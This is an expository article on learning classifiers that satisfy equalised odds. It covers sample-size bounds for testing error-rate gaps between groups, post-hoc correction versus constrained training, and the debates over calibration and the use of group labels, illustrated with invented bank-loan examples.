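# Learning classifiers with equal error rates when group labels are missing or unreliable

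## Equal error rates and what the 2017 paper assumed

A classifier is a rule that uses what an organisation knows about a person to make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Every classifier makes mistakes, and its error rates are often higher for one sex or racial group than for another. A classifier satisfies a statistical criterion called equalised odds when people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a "yes" whichever group they belong to. Psychometricians debated related criteria for school and job tests in the 1960s and 1970s. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and gave a method for adjusting a finished classifier to satisfy it. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) studied how to learn such a classifier from a limited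 amount of data. Both methods require each person's group label, which in practice is often wrong, deliberately scrambled or missing.

Woodworth and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that decides whether to approve loans. Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay a loan and Y = 0 for one who would default. X is the set of features the bank has on file, such as finances, education, housing history and languages spoken. A is the protected attribute, on which the bank must not discriminate. Here it is sex, with A = 0 for men and A = 1 for women, and a person's group label is the value of A in their record. Ŷ is the prediction, with Ŷ = 1 for approval. Dropping A from the inputs does little to prevent discrimination, because A can usually be inferred from enough innocuous features together.

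Four rates describe how such a classifier treats the two groups:

γ_ya = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a)

The first index is the outcome and the second is the group. For example, γ_10 is the true positive rate for men (the share of male repayers whom the bank approves), and γ_01 is the false positive rate for women (the share of female defaulters whom it approves). Equalised odds means that Ŷ is independent of A given Y. For yes/no predictions and two groups, this means γ_10 = γ_11 and γ_00 = γ_01.

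An invented bank with 1,000 applicants shows the arithmetic.

| | Men who would repay | Men who would default | Women who would repay | Women who would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Approved | 320 | 40 | 120 | 30 |
| Rate | γ_10 = 0.80 | γ_00 = 0.20 | γ_11 = 0.60 | γ_01 = 0.15 |

True positive rates differ by 0.20 and false positive rates by 0.05. The error-rate gap is the larger difference, 0.20. Woodworth and colleagues call a predictor α-discriminatory when its gap is at most α, so this one is 0.2-discriminatory but not 0.1-discriminatory. Each column of the table is a group-outcome cell, and P_ya is that cell's share of the population. Here P_10 is 0.4 and the other three are 0.2. The rates are shares within a cell because, if the gap compared shares of the whole population, a bank could refuse every member of a very small cell and hardly change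 the gap.

Equalised odds does not require equal approval rates. The bank approves 60% of the men and 37.5% of the women, and some of that difference would remain even with a perfect classifier, because two thirds of the men would repay and only half of the women. The share of a group who would repay is its base rate, p. A group's approval rate is p times its true positive rate plus (1 − p) times its false positive rate. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) use this identity in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* to show that both kinds of equality can hold at once only if the base rates match, or if the true and false positive rates are equal and the classifier is no better than chance. Hardt and colleagues chose equal error rates partly because the perfect predictor Ŷ = Y always satisfies them, whereas requiring equal approval rates can rule it out.

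### Correcting a finished classifier

The method of Hardt and colleagues changes only the trained model's output. It sorts the applicants into four pools by that output and by sex: approved men, refused men, approved women and refused women. It then assigns each pool a probability of final approval, p_ŷa = P(Ỹ = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a), where Ỹ is the corrected decision. The first index is now the model's output and the second is the group. These four probabilities describe every correction that uses only the output and the group label.

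The new error rates follow at once. A man who would repay lands in the approved pool with probability 0.80 and in the refused pool with probability 0.20, so his chance of a loan becomes 0.80·p_10 + 0.20·p_00. Equalised odds then imposes two equality constraints, one for repayers and one for defaulters:

0.80·p_10 + 0.20·p_00 = 0.60·p_11 + 0.40·p_01

0.20·p_10 + 0.80·p_00 = 0.15·p_11 + 0.85·p_01

Many choices satisfy both, including approving nobody, and the bank wants the one with the fewest mistakes. Counting wrongly refused repayers and wrongly approved defaulters in each pool gives 600 − 280·p_10 + 80·p_00 − 90·p_11 + 90·p_01 expected mistakes per thousand applicants. The objective and constraints are linear in the four unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves immediately. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under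 imperfect group information*, write the program in this form and note that it can have more than one best solution.

For the invented bank, the best solution is p_10 = 0.75, p_11 = 1 and p_00 = p_01 = 0. Decisions for women do not change. Each man the model approved now has a one in four chance of losing the loan. Ninety men lose one, and eighty of them would have repaid it. Both groups end up with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.15, and mistakes rise from 230 to 300 per thousand.

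Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that under equalised odds the bank must classify everyone as poorly as the group it classifies worst. They count this as an incentive for the bank to improve its model. If the model is bad at recognising creditworthy women, the bank now bears the loss instead of the women, and only the bank can pay for better data.

The method's output is random, so two men with identical files can get different answers. The bank also needs the group label twice. It needs the label in the data to compute the four probabilities, and it needs each applicant's label at the moment of decision, because which probabilities apply depends on the applicant's sex.

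When the model produces a score instead of a yes or no, the same idea works by giving each group its own cut-off, or a pair of cut-offs with a random decision for people who score between them. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with four racial categories as the protected groups and a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default. A single cut-off for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equalising only the true positive rates, a weaker criterion that they call equal opportunity, earned 92.8%. Full equalised odds earned 80.2%, and equal approval rates 69.8%. They also proved that if the score is the exact probability of repayment given X and A, no predictor that satisfies equalised odds beats the corrected one. Trained models don't give that exact probability, and the corrected classifier is sometimes much worse as a result.

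### Objections and replies

Lenders and courts often want scores to be calibrated within groups, meaning that a score implies the same probability for everyone. For example, about 70% of women with a score of 0.7 should repay, and so should about 70% of men with that score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration within groups conflicts with equal error rates. Take a group with base rate p, and let u be the average score among its defaulters and v the average among its repayers. Calibration makes the average score over the whole group equal to p, so (1 − p)u + pv = p, which rearranges to u/(1 − v) = p/(1 − p). The version of equalised odds for scores requires u and v to be the same in both groups, which makes the left side the same for both. If the base rates differ, the right side differs, so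 both conditions can hold only if v = 1 and u = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the conditions hold approximately, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

The invented bank is an example of the yes/no version. After the correction, men's and women's error rates match exactly, yet 89% of approved men repay (240 of 270) and only 80% of approved women do (120 of 150). The same arithmetic was behind the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists showed that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants, and its developers answered that its predictive values were equal across races.

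None of the replies resolves the conflict, so the debate is over which property to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe in the textbook chapter *Classification* that ordinary training tends to produce approximate calibration within groups even when it isn't required, so requiring calibration changes little. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that equally accurate scores bear on what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act.

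Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, raise a different objection to equal error rates. Suppose a bank knows everyone's exact probability of repayment and approves anyone above 80%. One group has 100 people at 90% and 100 at 50%; the other has 50 at 90% and 150 at 50%. Both groups face the same rule, but the bank approves 64% of the people who would repay in the first group (90 of 140) and 38% in the second (45 of 120). Even an accurate model produces different error rates when the distribution of risk differs between groups. To remove the difference, the bank would have to refuse some safe borrowers or accept some risky ones, which can leave members of both groups worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel instead propose a single cut-off for everyone, set by the costs and benefits of each kind of decision.

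The argument is sound if the risk estimates are accurate and mistakes harm everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves give an example where the estimates fail. A bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, can have perfectly calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people who live in poor districts. Comparing true positive rates could reveal this problem, but a calibration check would not. Barocas and colleagues frame the issue as who bears the harm of misclassification, and add that publishing error rates by group gives the organisation a reason to collect better data.

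Another weakness is that all four rates condition on the recorded outcome, Y, so equal rates mean very little if the record is biased. Police arrest Black and white Americans at different rates for the same minor drug offences, and a model of future arrests inherits the difference. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the usual remedy of predicting arrests for violent crime, where the bias is probably smaller. Bargh and colleagues regard loan repayment as a reasonably objective outcome and past hiring decisions as a doubtful one. Even repayment records are incomplete, since a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues accept that a biased outcome is a problem and call for scrutiny of the outcome in each domain. Barocas and colleagues go further and argue that a bad outcome variable undermines any model trained to predict it, and that where nobody can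 agree on a good one, it may be right not to train a model at all.

Several of these papers treat unequal error rates as a symptom to investigate. Hardt and colleagues give the best reason for doing so. They construct two situations with the same joint distribution of outcome, group and score. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership itself, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which actually determines repayment and happens to differ between groups. Most people would judge the two situations very differently, but no test based only on outcome, group and score can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues conclude that failing such a test calls for further scrutiny but does not prove unfairness, and that passing does not prove fairness. Hellman similarly argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false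 negatives is not itself unfair but gives good reason to suspect unfairness.

This diagnostic reading seems more defensible, but it does not make the statistical problem easier, because an auditor needs reliable estimates of the four rates as much as an engineer who wants to equalise them does.

### From a known population to a sample

Hardt and colleagues assume that the bank knows the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome, and they do not consider errors in estimating it. Woodworth and colleagues do not make this assumption, and they state their results in terms of statistical learning theory.

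A training sample is a list of n past cases, which the theory treats as independent random draws from the population. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learning method can choose from, such as all rules of the form "approve if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a cut-off". A richer class is more likely to contain a good rule, but also more likely to contain one that fits chance patterns in the sample and fails on new cases.

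The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures that richness. It is the size of the largest set of cases on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, the rules "approve if income exceeds t" have VC dimension 1. A single applicant can get either answer, depending on t, but with two applicants on different incomes, no choice of t approves the poorer and refuses the richer. Rules that compare a weighted sum of d features with an adjustable cut-off have VC dimension d + 1. The higher the VC dimension, the more data a method needs before its performance on the sample reliably indicates its performance on the population.

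Any sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so guarantees carry the phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ". With δ = 0.05, the bound on the error or on the gap holds for at least 95% of the samples the bank might have drawn, and may fail for the rest. This probability describes the random draw of the sample, not any individual applicant. A smaller δ requires more data, though not much more, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

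In the 2017 analysis, every case in the training sample is a triple (x, a, y): features, group label, outcome. Woodworth and colleagues assume that every group label is present and correct, so their theorems do not cover wrong or missing labels. Suppose the bank's clerks had recorded some men, chosen at random, as women. The group recorded as women who would repay would then include some men, and its approval rate would rise from 0.60 towards 0.80, making the gap look smaller than it is. The theorems would still hold for the recorded groups, but the aim is to equalise error rates between the actual groups.

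Only later authors, therefore, applied the 2017 results or the earlier correction to imperfect labels. Awasthi and colleagues, for example, studied what happens when the bank computes the four approval probabilities from corrupted labels and then applies those probabilities to people whose true group it knows.

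## Testing whether error rates differ between groups

Even with a correct group label for everyone, a bank sees only a sample of applicants, so it cannot establish that two error rates are exactly equal. Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which two people in one group and three in the other have the same outcome. Suppose two men and three women would repay. The approved share of the men can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the approved share of the women 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Only 0 and 1 appear on both lists, so the rates match only if the bank approves all five people or none of them. If another two men and three women would default, the only classifiers with equal error rates in the sample are those that approve everyone, refuse everyone, are always right or are always wrong. With more people of each outcome in each group, the rates can match more closely, but an exact match in one sample would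 almost certainly not recur in the next.

The workable criterion is therefore approximate equality, meaning that error rates differ between groups by at most α, with each rate computed within its cell (for example, among men who would repay). If the gap were computed from joint probabilities, which are shares of all applicants, and men who would repay made up 1% of applicants, refusing all of them would change the gap by at most 0.01.

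### The sample test

The test of Woodworth and colleagues takes the four rates from the sample, finds the larger of the two differences, and flags the classifier if this sample gap exceeds α/2. Their Lemma 1 gives a sample size at which the test works:

n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α² min P_ya)

Here min P_ya is the share of the smallest cell and the logarithm is natural. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test then passes a classifier whose true gap is zero and flags one whose true gap is α or more. The lemma gives no guarantee for gaps in between. With α = 0.1, a classifier whose true gap is 0.05 is exactly at the threshold, so the test could easily pass or flag it. A pass is therefore evidence that the gap is below α, but a flag is evidence only that the gap is above zero.

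The threshold lies halfway between zero and α, so the proof needs to show only that the sample gap rarely strays from the true gap by as much as α/2. That is the job of Lemma 2. If n > 8 log(8/δ) / min P_ya, then with probability at least 1 − δ the two gaps differ by no more than

2 √( log(16/δ) / (n min P_ya) )

The proof starts with a single cell, which contains nP_ya of the n applicants on average. By Chernoff's inequality, which limits how far a random count strays from its mean, the chance that the cell holds fewer than half that number is at most exp(−nP_ya/8). The condition on n makes this at most δ/8. If the cell holds at least nP_ya/2 people, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a similar limit for averages, the chance that its sample approval rate misses the true rate by more than t is at most 2 exp(−t²nP_ya). Setting t = √(log(16/δ)/(nP_ya)) makes this δ/8 as well. Each cell therefore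 has too few people or too large an error with probability at most δ/4, and the chance that this happens in any of the four cells is at most δ. If it happens in none, the difference between two rates is off by at most the sum of their errors, which gives the 2 in front of the square root. Lemma 1 follows by using δ/2 in place of δ and making n large enough that the whole expression stays below α/2.

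### How loose the bound is

For α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a smallest cell containing 5% of applicants, the sample size is 16 × ln(640) / (0.01 × 0.05). Since ln(640) is about 6.46, this is about 207,000 applicants, with about 10,300 in the smallest cell.

Few auditors have that many records, and they don't need them, because Lemma 1 gives a number that is enough and makes no attempt at the smallest one. Statisticians normally plan such a comparison with a power calculation. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a common approximate formula for the number of people needed in each group:

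½ · ( (z₁ + z₂) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂) )²

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the two error rates, and z₁ and z₂ are values from the normal distribution, set by the tolerated chances of a false alarm and of a miss. A ten-point gap is hardest to detect when the rates are 45% and 55%. In that case, with a 5% chance each of a false alarm and a miss, the formula gives about 650 people per cell. If the smallest cell is 5% of applicants, the bank needs about 13,000 applicants, or about 15,000 if it allows for making two comparisons, one among repayers and one among defaulters.

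The 2017 bound is about sixteen times the smaller figure. A factor of two comes from allowing the cell to be half its expected size, and another two from assuming that both rates err by the maximum in opposite directions. The remaining factor of four comes from inequalities that hold at every sample size and from dividing δ among so many possible failures. Both calculations respond in the same way to a smaller cell or a smaller gap:

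| Smallest cell | Lemma 1, α = 0.1 | Power calculation, α = 0.1 | Lemma 1, α = 0.05 | Power calculation, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52,000 | 3,200 | 207,000 | 13,000 |
| 5% | 207,000 | 13,000 | 827,000 | 52,000 |
| 1% | 1,034,000 | 65,000 | 4,135,000 | 260,000 |

The number of people needed to detect a real gap varies widely. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues applied their formula to published true positive rates for five face-recognition systems, using a one-sided 5% test with 90% power. One system recognised 65.0% of Asian women and 79.8% of Asian men, and detecting that gap would take about 150 people per group. The same system recognised 85.6% of Black women and 86.8% of Black men, and detecting that gap would take about 13,700 people per group.

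### Why the rarest cell sets the cost

Only people in a cell provide evidence about its rate, and a random sample of n applicants contains about nP_ya of them. In a planning exercise for models that predict acute kidney injury, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* reports that a sample of 511, the recommended minimum for the model as a whole, would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. The number of Asian patients who developed the injury would be even smaller.

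An auditor who can choose whom to sample needs far fewer people. Sampling 650 from each of the four cells, or 2,600 in total, would be enough however rare the cells are in the population. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) accordingly measures the size of an audit by its smallest group sample, which has to be of order 1/ε² to estimate a difference in approval rates to within ε. Sampling for error rates is harder because they depend on outcomes. A bank can seek out more women, but it cannot tell which of them will repay until their loans have run. Woodworth and colleagues see the bottleneck as a reason to sample more people from minority groups and record more of their outcomes.

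We can check whether a better test would need fewer people by comparing two populations. In the first, the bank approves half of the applicants in every cell, so the gap is zero. The second is identical except that the approval rate in the smallest cell, which makes up a share P of the population, is ½ + α, so the gap is α. A working test must distinguish the two populations, and only applicants from the smallest cell help it do so.

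The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much an observation helps to distinguish two distributions. For two yes-or-no rates p and q, it is at most (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses this bound in a similar argument. With p = ½ + α and q = ½, the bound is 4α². An applicant falls in the cell with probability P, so the divergence is at most 4Pα² per applicant and 4nPα² for the sample of n.

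Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any one event, such as the test raising a flag. Here the distance is at most α√(2nP). Le Cam's inequality, which *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives from a more general result, then implies that the larger of the test's two error probabilities is at least ½(1 − α√(2nP)). To bring that down to 5%, the sample must satisfy

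n ≥ 0.405 / (α²P)

For α = 0.1 and P = 0.05, this is 810 applicants. That figure is far too low for planning an audit, because the inequalities understate how many applicants a test needs. But the requirement grows as 1/(α²P), as in Lemma 1, so a better test can reduce only the constant factor.

Woodworth and colleagues argue informally that the dependence on P_ya is unavoidable, because a rare cell still needs enough samples of its own, but they do not prove this lower bound. The lower bound they prove, Theorem 2, concerns the first step of their training procedure, where the gap can also grow with the size of the hypothesis class. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) proved a lower bound for detection in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*. They considered |G| groups of equal size and measured each group's distance from the average rate. With a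 random sample, any test that reliably distinguishes a largest gap of zero from one of ε needs at least order |G|/ε² observations. Each group's share P is 1/|G|, so this is the same 1/(ε²P) bound.

### Reading an audit

Many published audits call a model fair because they find no statistically significant difference between two error rates, but almost any model would pass this test with a small enough sample. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose requiring auditors to show that the groups are equivalent. The auditor sets the largest acceptable difference in advance and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

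Their worked examples allow the ratio of two true positive rates to range from 0.80 to 1.25. They assume that the model performs equally well in both groups and calculate how many patients an auditor needs for an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is within this range. With a true positive rate of 75% and a disadvantaged group that makes up a quarter of patients, the auditor needs about 600 patients when half of all patients have the disease, 1,200 when a quarter do, 3,100 when 10% do and 30,700 when 1% do. In each case, roughly 75 of the patients are in the disadvantaged group and have the disease, so the fifty-fold increase in total sample size is almost entirely due to such patients becoming rarer.

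When a test for equivalence uses the ratio of two groups' rates, the number of patients it needs depends on which rate the auditor compares. Showing equivalence takes about 1,200 patients with true positive rates of 75%, but about 11,100 with the matching false negative rates of 25%, although both rates describe the same errors. The error-rate gap in the 2017 paper avoids this problem because it is a difference, which is the same size for either rate.

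Audits from 2026 show that these comparisons can rest on little data. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true positive rates by race on hospital data for diabetes, using 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. If the true rates are near one half, the 95% interval for such a difference extends about 23 percentage points either way, and it is wider in practice because some patients were readmitted more than once. Of 60 pass-or-fail verdicts against a limit of 0.05, 17 had an interval that contained the limit. Six of those 17 verdicts changed when the same model ran under different numerical settings, while none of the other 43 did.

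The company Anterior audited its own system for deciding whether insurance will cover a treatment. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports error rates within one percentage point of each other across every attribute, against a tolerance of five points. The audit had enough power for sex, age and socioeconomic status but limited power for race. The company attributes the limited power to small subgroups and does not count it as evidence of parity. The race result would still pass under the rule of Watson and colleagues because its interval stayed within the tolerance, though by a smaller margin. All of these sample sizes are based on the assumption that group labels are correct. Predicted labels can bias the estimated gap, and a larger sample does not remove that bias.

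### Many groups at once

A classifier can perform well on average for women and for older people but poorly for older women. Checking every combination of protected attributes would reveal this, but ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and most will be rare. The main difficulty is that rare groups have too few examples to estimate their error rates precisely. The number of comparisons matters less, because a bound like Lemma 2 depends only on its logarithm.

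Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this with 50,000 observations and a gap of 0.1. With 18 yes-or-no attributes and groups of equal size, no test can keep its error probability as low as 45%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. By their formula, an error probability of 5% is already impossible with 11 attributes. To test for a gap in false positive rates, all 50,000 observations have to be defaulters.

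They avoid this problem by replacing the largest gap with a weaker measure, the average gap over the worst-treated groups that together carry a fixed share of the total weight, such as a tenth. For a fixed gap and share, the required sample size then grows only with the square root of the number of groups. It does not grow at all if the auditor can choose which groups to sample and no single group carries much weight. A considerable drawback is that a severe gap confined to one tiny group hardly changes the average, and finding such groups is a large part of the reason for looking at combinations.

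Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, keep every group separate and adapt the test to its size. They use a normal approximation when each relevant count is at least 30, and a Bayesian calculation otherwise. Their main results concern approval rates, but a general theorem extends the large-sample test to other measures. They also calculate how large a group must be for even the most extreme result to count as evidence. If a classifier refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can show that it is at a disadvantage, because 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time at that rate. When the test compares error rates, more groups will be too small, since each group first has to be divided by outcome.

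Ferrara and colleagues also criticise an earlier measure that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. This weighting makes estimates steadier, but it has the same fault as joint probabilities, because a large gap for a small group may have little effect on the measure.

Significance tests can also overlook small groups, which matters more when the test guides training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a training method that penalises a subgroup's gap only when there is enough evidence that it is more than sampling noise. This keeps the model from wasting capacity on noise. But a small subgroup may never provide enough evidence of a real gap, and the method then does nothing to reduce it.

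## Correcting a finished model or constraining its training

A bank whose classifier fails the test can close the gap in error rates between groups in two main ways. Post-hoc correction changes the existing model's outputs without retraining it. Constrained training builds a new model that makes as few training errors as possible while keeping the gap below a limit.

Correcting a finished model is much easier than constraining its training. Correction needs the model's output, the group and the outcome for a sample of past applicants, but none of their features. Woodworth and colleagues point out that the bank can repeat the correction as new outcomes come in, without retraining. Correction also works on models that the bank cannot retrain. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives the examples of a vendor that updates its model on its own schedule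 and an online service that returns only predictions. Constrained training requires the features, control of the training process and more computing. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), one widely used method took about ten times as long to fit as the ordinary model underneath it.

In return, constrained training can find a different rule, whereas correction can only adjust the old rule's decisions. Constrained training can also produce a rule that uses features alone, so the bank needs group labels for the past applicants in its training data but not for the new applicants it judges. The correction of Hardt and colleagues needs group labels for both.

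### Two examples where correction fails

Woodworth and colleagues constructed a population in which correction does badly. Half of the people have outcome Y = 1. The group label A differs from the outcome with probability ε, and a single yes-or-no feature X differs from it with probability 2ε, independently of A once the outcome is known. Suppose that ε = 0.1, A is sex as before, and X records whether an applicant has savings. A thousand applicants then look like this:

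| | Would repay | Would default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with savings | 360 | 10 | 97.3% |
| Women without savings | 90 | 40 | 69.2% |
| Men with savings | 40 | 90 | 30.8% |
| Men without savings | 10 | 360 | 2.7% |

The most accurate classifier approves everyone more likely than not to repay, which means every woman and no man. It makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 10%. Its error-rate gap is 1, the largest possible.

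The bank then applies the correction, which can use only the model's output and the applicant's sex. Because these are identical here, the correction can only approve women with some probability p and men with some probability q. Equalised odds requires that women and men who would repay be approved at the same rate, so p = q. The decision then doesn't depend on anything about the applicant, and because half of the applicants would repay, the error rate is 50% whatever p is.

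Approving everyone with savings would be a much better rule. It accepts 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds with an error rate of 20%. Woodworth and colleagues show that correction also misses a much better rule when the bank trains with the hinge loss, a convex substitute for counting mistakes. The corrected predictor has a hinge loss of 1, while a predictor that uses only savings achieves 4ε, or 0.4.

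The bank could have avoided this failure by keeping the model's probabilities instead of reducing them to yes or no. With the four probabilities in the table, it could approve women above 80% and men above 20%. This would approve exactly the applicants with savings and bring the error rate back to 20%.

Example 2 in the same paper shows that having a score is not always enough. The bank uses the same population but predicts repayment with a linear formula, w₁X + w₂A + b, and minimises the squared loss (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome). It also limits the total weight, |w₁| + |w₂|, to ½ − 2ε, or 0.3. Such limits are common because they stop a model from fitting noise in a small sample.

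Sex is the slightly better predictor, so the best formula gives it all the weight. Every woman gets a score of 0.65 and every man 0.35, for a squared loss of 0.1525. Because this score contains no information about savings, and no choice of cut-offs can restore it, the corrected predictor gives everyone 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25. Putting the weight on savings instead would have satisfied equalised odds with a loss of 0.1825. Woodworth and colleagues get the same result by limiting the number of features instead of the total weight, since a model that may use only one feature will use sex.

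This failure occurs only when the limit is tight. With ε = 0.1, the best formula puts weight on savings once the limit exceeds 5/13, or about 0.38. With no limit, the two weights add up to about 0.95. Even a tiny weight on savings gives savers a higher score than non-savers of the same sex, so separate cut-offs for men and women then bring the error rate back to 20%.

### What a good risk score guarantees

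Hardt and colleagues give a short proof that no equalised-odds classifier beats the corrected one when the score is R*, the exact probability of repayment. The proof starts with any rule that uses an applicant's whole file and satisfies equalised odds. For each applicant, a new rule applies the original rule to the file of a randomly chosen person with the same score and group, so the new rule depends only on score and group. Because R* is exact, the rest of the file adds no information about whether the applicant will repay, and swapping files leaves all four error rates unchanged.

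Their near-optimality theorem extends this to a score R that is only close to R*. Let d be the largest difference, over all four group-outcome cells and all cut-offs t, between the share of people with R above t and the share with R* above t. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, some correction of R satisfies equalised odds and has an expected loss of at most

(loss of the best equalised-odds predictor) + 2√2·d

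If d is 0.02, for example, correction costs at most 5.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with the best rule of any kind.

Example 1 violates the assumption that the bank corrects a risk score. A classifier trained to make the fewest mistakes only has to put each probability on the right side of one half, so its output can be very far from R*. Example 2 has a score and a suitable loss, but the limit on the weights excludes R* and everything near it. In both cases d is 1, its maximum, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

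Woodworth and colleagues correctly object that no method can learn R* from a finite sample for every possible population. A bank can't measure d either, because it doesn't know R*. The theorem is therefore a reason to work on making the score accurate, but a bank can't use it to check whether its own score is accurate enough. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) supports similar advice for a different problem, predicting a number while giving every group the same distribution of predictions. Its correction has the best achievable worst-case error when the underlying regression does, so practitioners can concentrate on the regression.

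### The dispute over using group labels at decision time

The theorem's guarantees all depend on treating applicants with the same score differently according to their group, which the law may not allow. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on similar grounds, and separate cut-offs for men and women appear to clearly violate it. Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the law is less of an obstacle than algorithm designers tend to assume, because it does not prohibit every use of a protected classification.

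Example 1 illustrates the moral objection to separate cut-offs. With them, the bank refuses a woman who has a 69% chance of repaying and approves a man who has a 31% chance. Yet the rule "approve anyone with savings" gives the same decision for every applicant without using their sex. Anyone who objects to separate cut-offs because of whom they refuse should therefore object equally to the savings rule. If the objection is only to the bank's use of the applicant's sex, the savings rule is acceptable, but the objector then has to explain why it matters so much how the bank reaches the same decisions.

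Hardt and colleagues show why there is no general answer. The best score uses group membership in the first of their two indistinguishable situations and only wealth in the second. In both, the correction subtracts group membership A, coded as −1 or 1, from the score. In the first situation, this removes an advantage that the original score gave to one group. In the second, it gives different scores to people who are equally wealthy and equally likely to repay, which they call "corrective discrimination".

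Methods that work without group labels at decision time still depend partly on information about group membership. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derived the most accurate rule that satisfies a limit on the gap when the label is unavailable. The rule uses the probability that a person belongs to each group given the rest of their file, so in effect it guesses the label and adjusts for the guess. It is hard to see why this would be fairer than using the true label, and it will be less accurate whenever the guess is poor. However, it lets the bank avoid asking each applicant for their group, which may be what the law or the applicants require.

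### Eleven thousand models

Many papers after 2016 reported training methods that beat post-hoc correction. Cruz and Hardt argue that most of these comparisons were unfair in two ways. Researchers usually made the corrected model satisfy equalised odds exactly while allowing the other methods some gap in error rates between groups, and they often gave the other methods a better underlying model.

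Cruz and Hardt addressed the first problem with a linear program that finds the best correction for any permitted gap. Permitting a gap also makes the correction less arbitrary, because exact equality can force the bank to randomise decisions for every group but one. In their worked example, a permitted gap of 0.05 removes the need for randomness.

To solve the second problem, they use a method they call "unprocessing". They take a model trained with a fairness method and choose the cut-off for each group that maximises accuracy, with no limit on the gap. This recovers the unconstrained classifier implicit in the model's scores, so they can compare it directly with ordinary models.

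They trained 11,000 models on 6 datasets and 11 evaluation tasks. The main experiments used five sets of American census records, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people, to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. The protected groups were four racial categories. They trained 1,000 models on each set, 50 versions of each of 20 methods, which combined four standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods or with none. They unprocessed all 1,000, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and corrected it to every size of error-rate gap in steps of 0.01. On test data, its corrected versions matched or beat all 1,000 original models at every gap size on every dataset.

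Fairness methods may still be useful, although this result is often summarised as showing that they aren't. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing was one that Cruz and Hardt had trained with a fairness method. They suggest that the extra computing these methods use may produce better scores. The finding is that a bank should get the most accurate scores it can, by any method, and then correct them.

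Cruz and Hardt do not dispute the mathematics of Examples 1 and 2, but reply that such cases did not arise in their data. They say this is probably because methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, produce scores close to the exact probabilities on tabular data. All of the most accurate models in the census experiments used gradient boosting. The explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody knows the exact probabilities for census records.

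Cruz and Hardt study only tabular data and leave images and text to future work. Their census datasets are far larger than those most organisations have. The corrected model also uses the recorded race of every person it classifies, and the analysis treats those records as correct, so the result is weak evidence for organisations with unreliable labels or none.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work on tabular data mostly supports correction but shows that it can also widen the gap between groups. Narla applied a standard software tool for group-specific cut-offs to eight evaluations, including lending, law school and health data. The equalised-odds gap shrank in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a gap above 0.2, although one law school dataset accounts for five of those 14. The gap for a gradient boosting model on that dataset fell from 0.528 to 0.007.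 But the gap grew in four of the seven combinations that started below 0.1. In farm lending, it rose from 0.073 to 0.177 for one model. If the gap is already small, correction may add more error than it removes.

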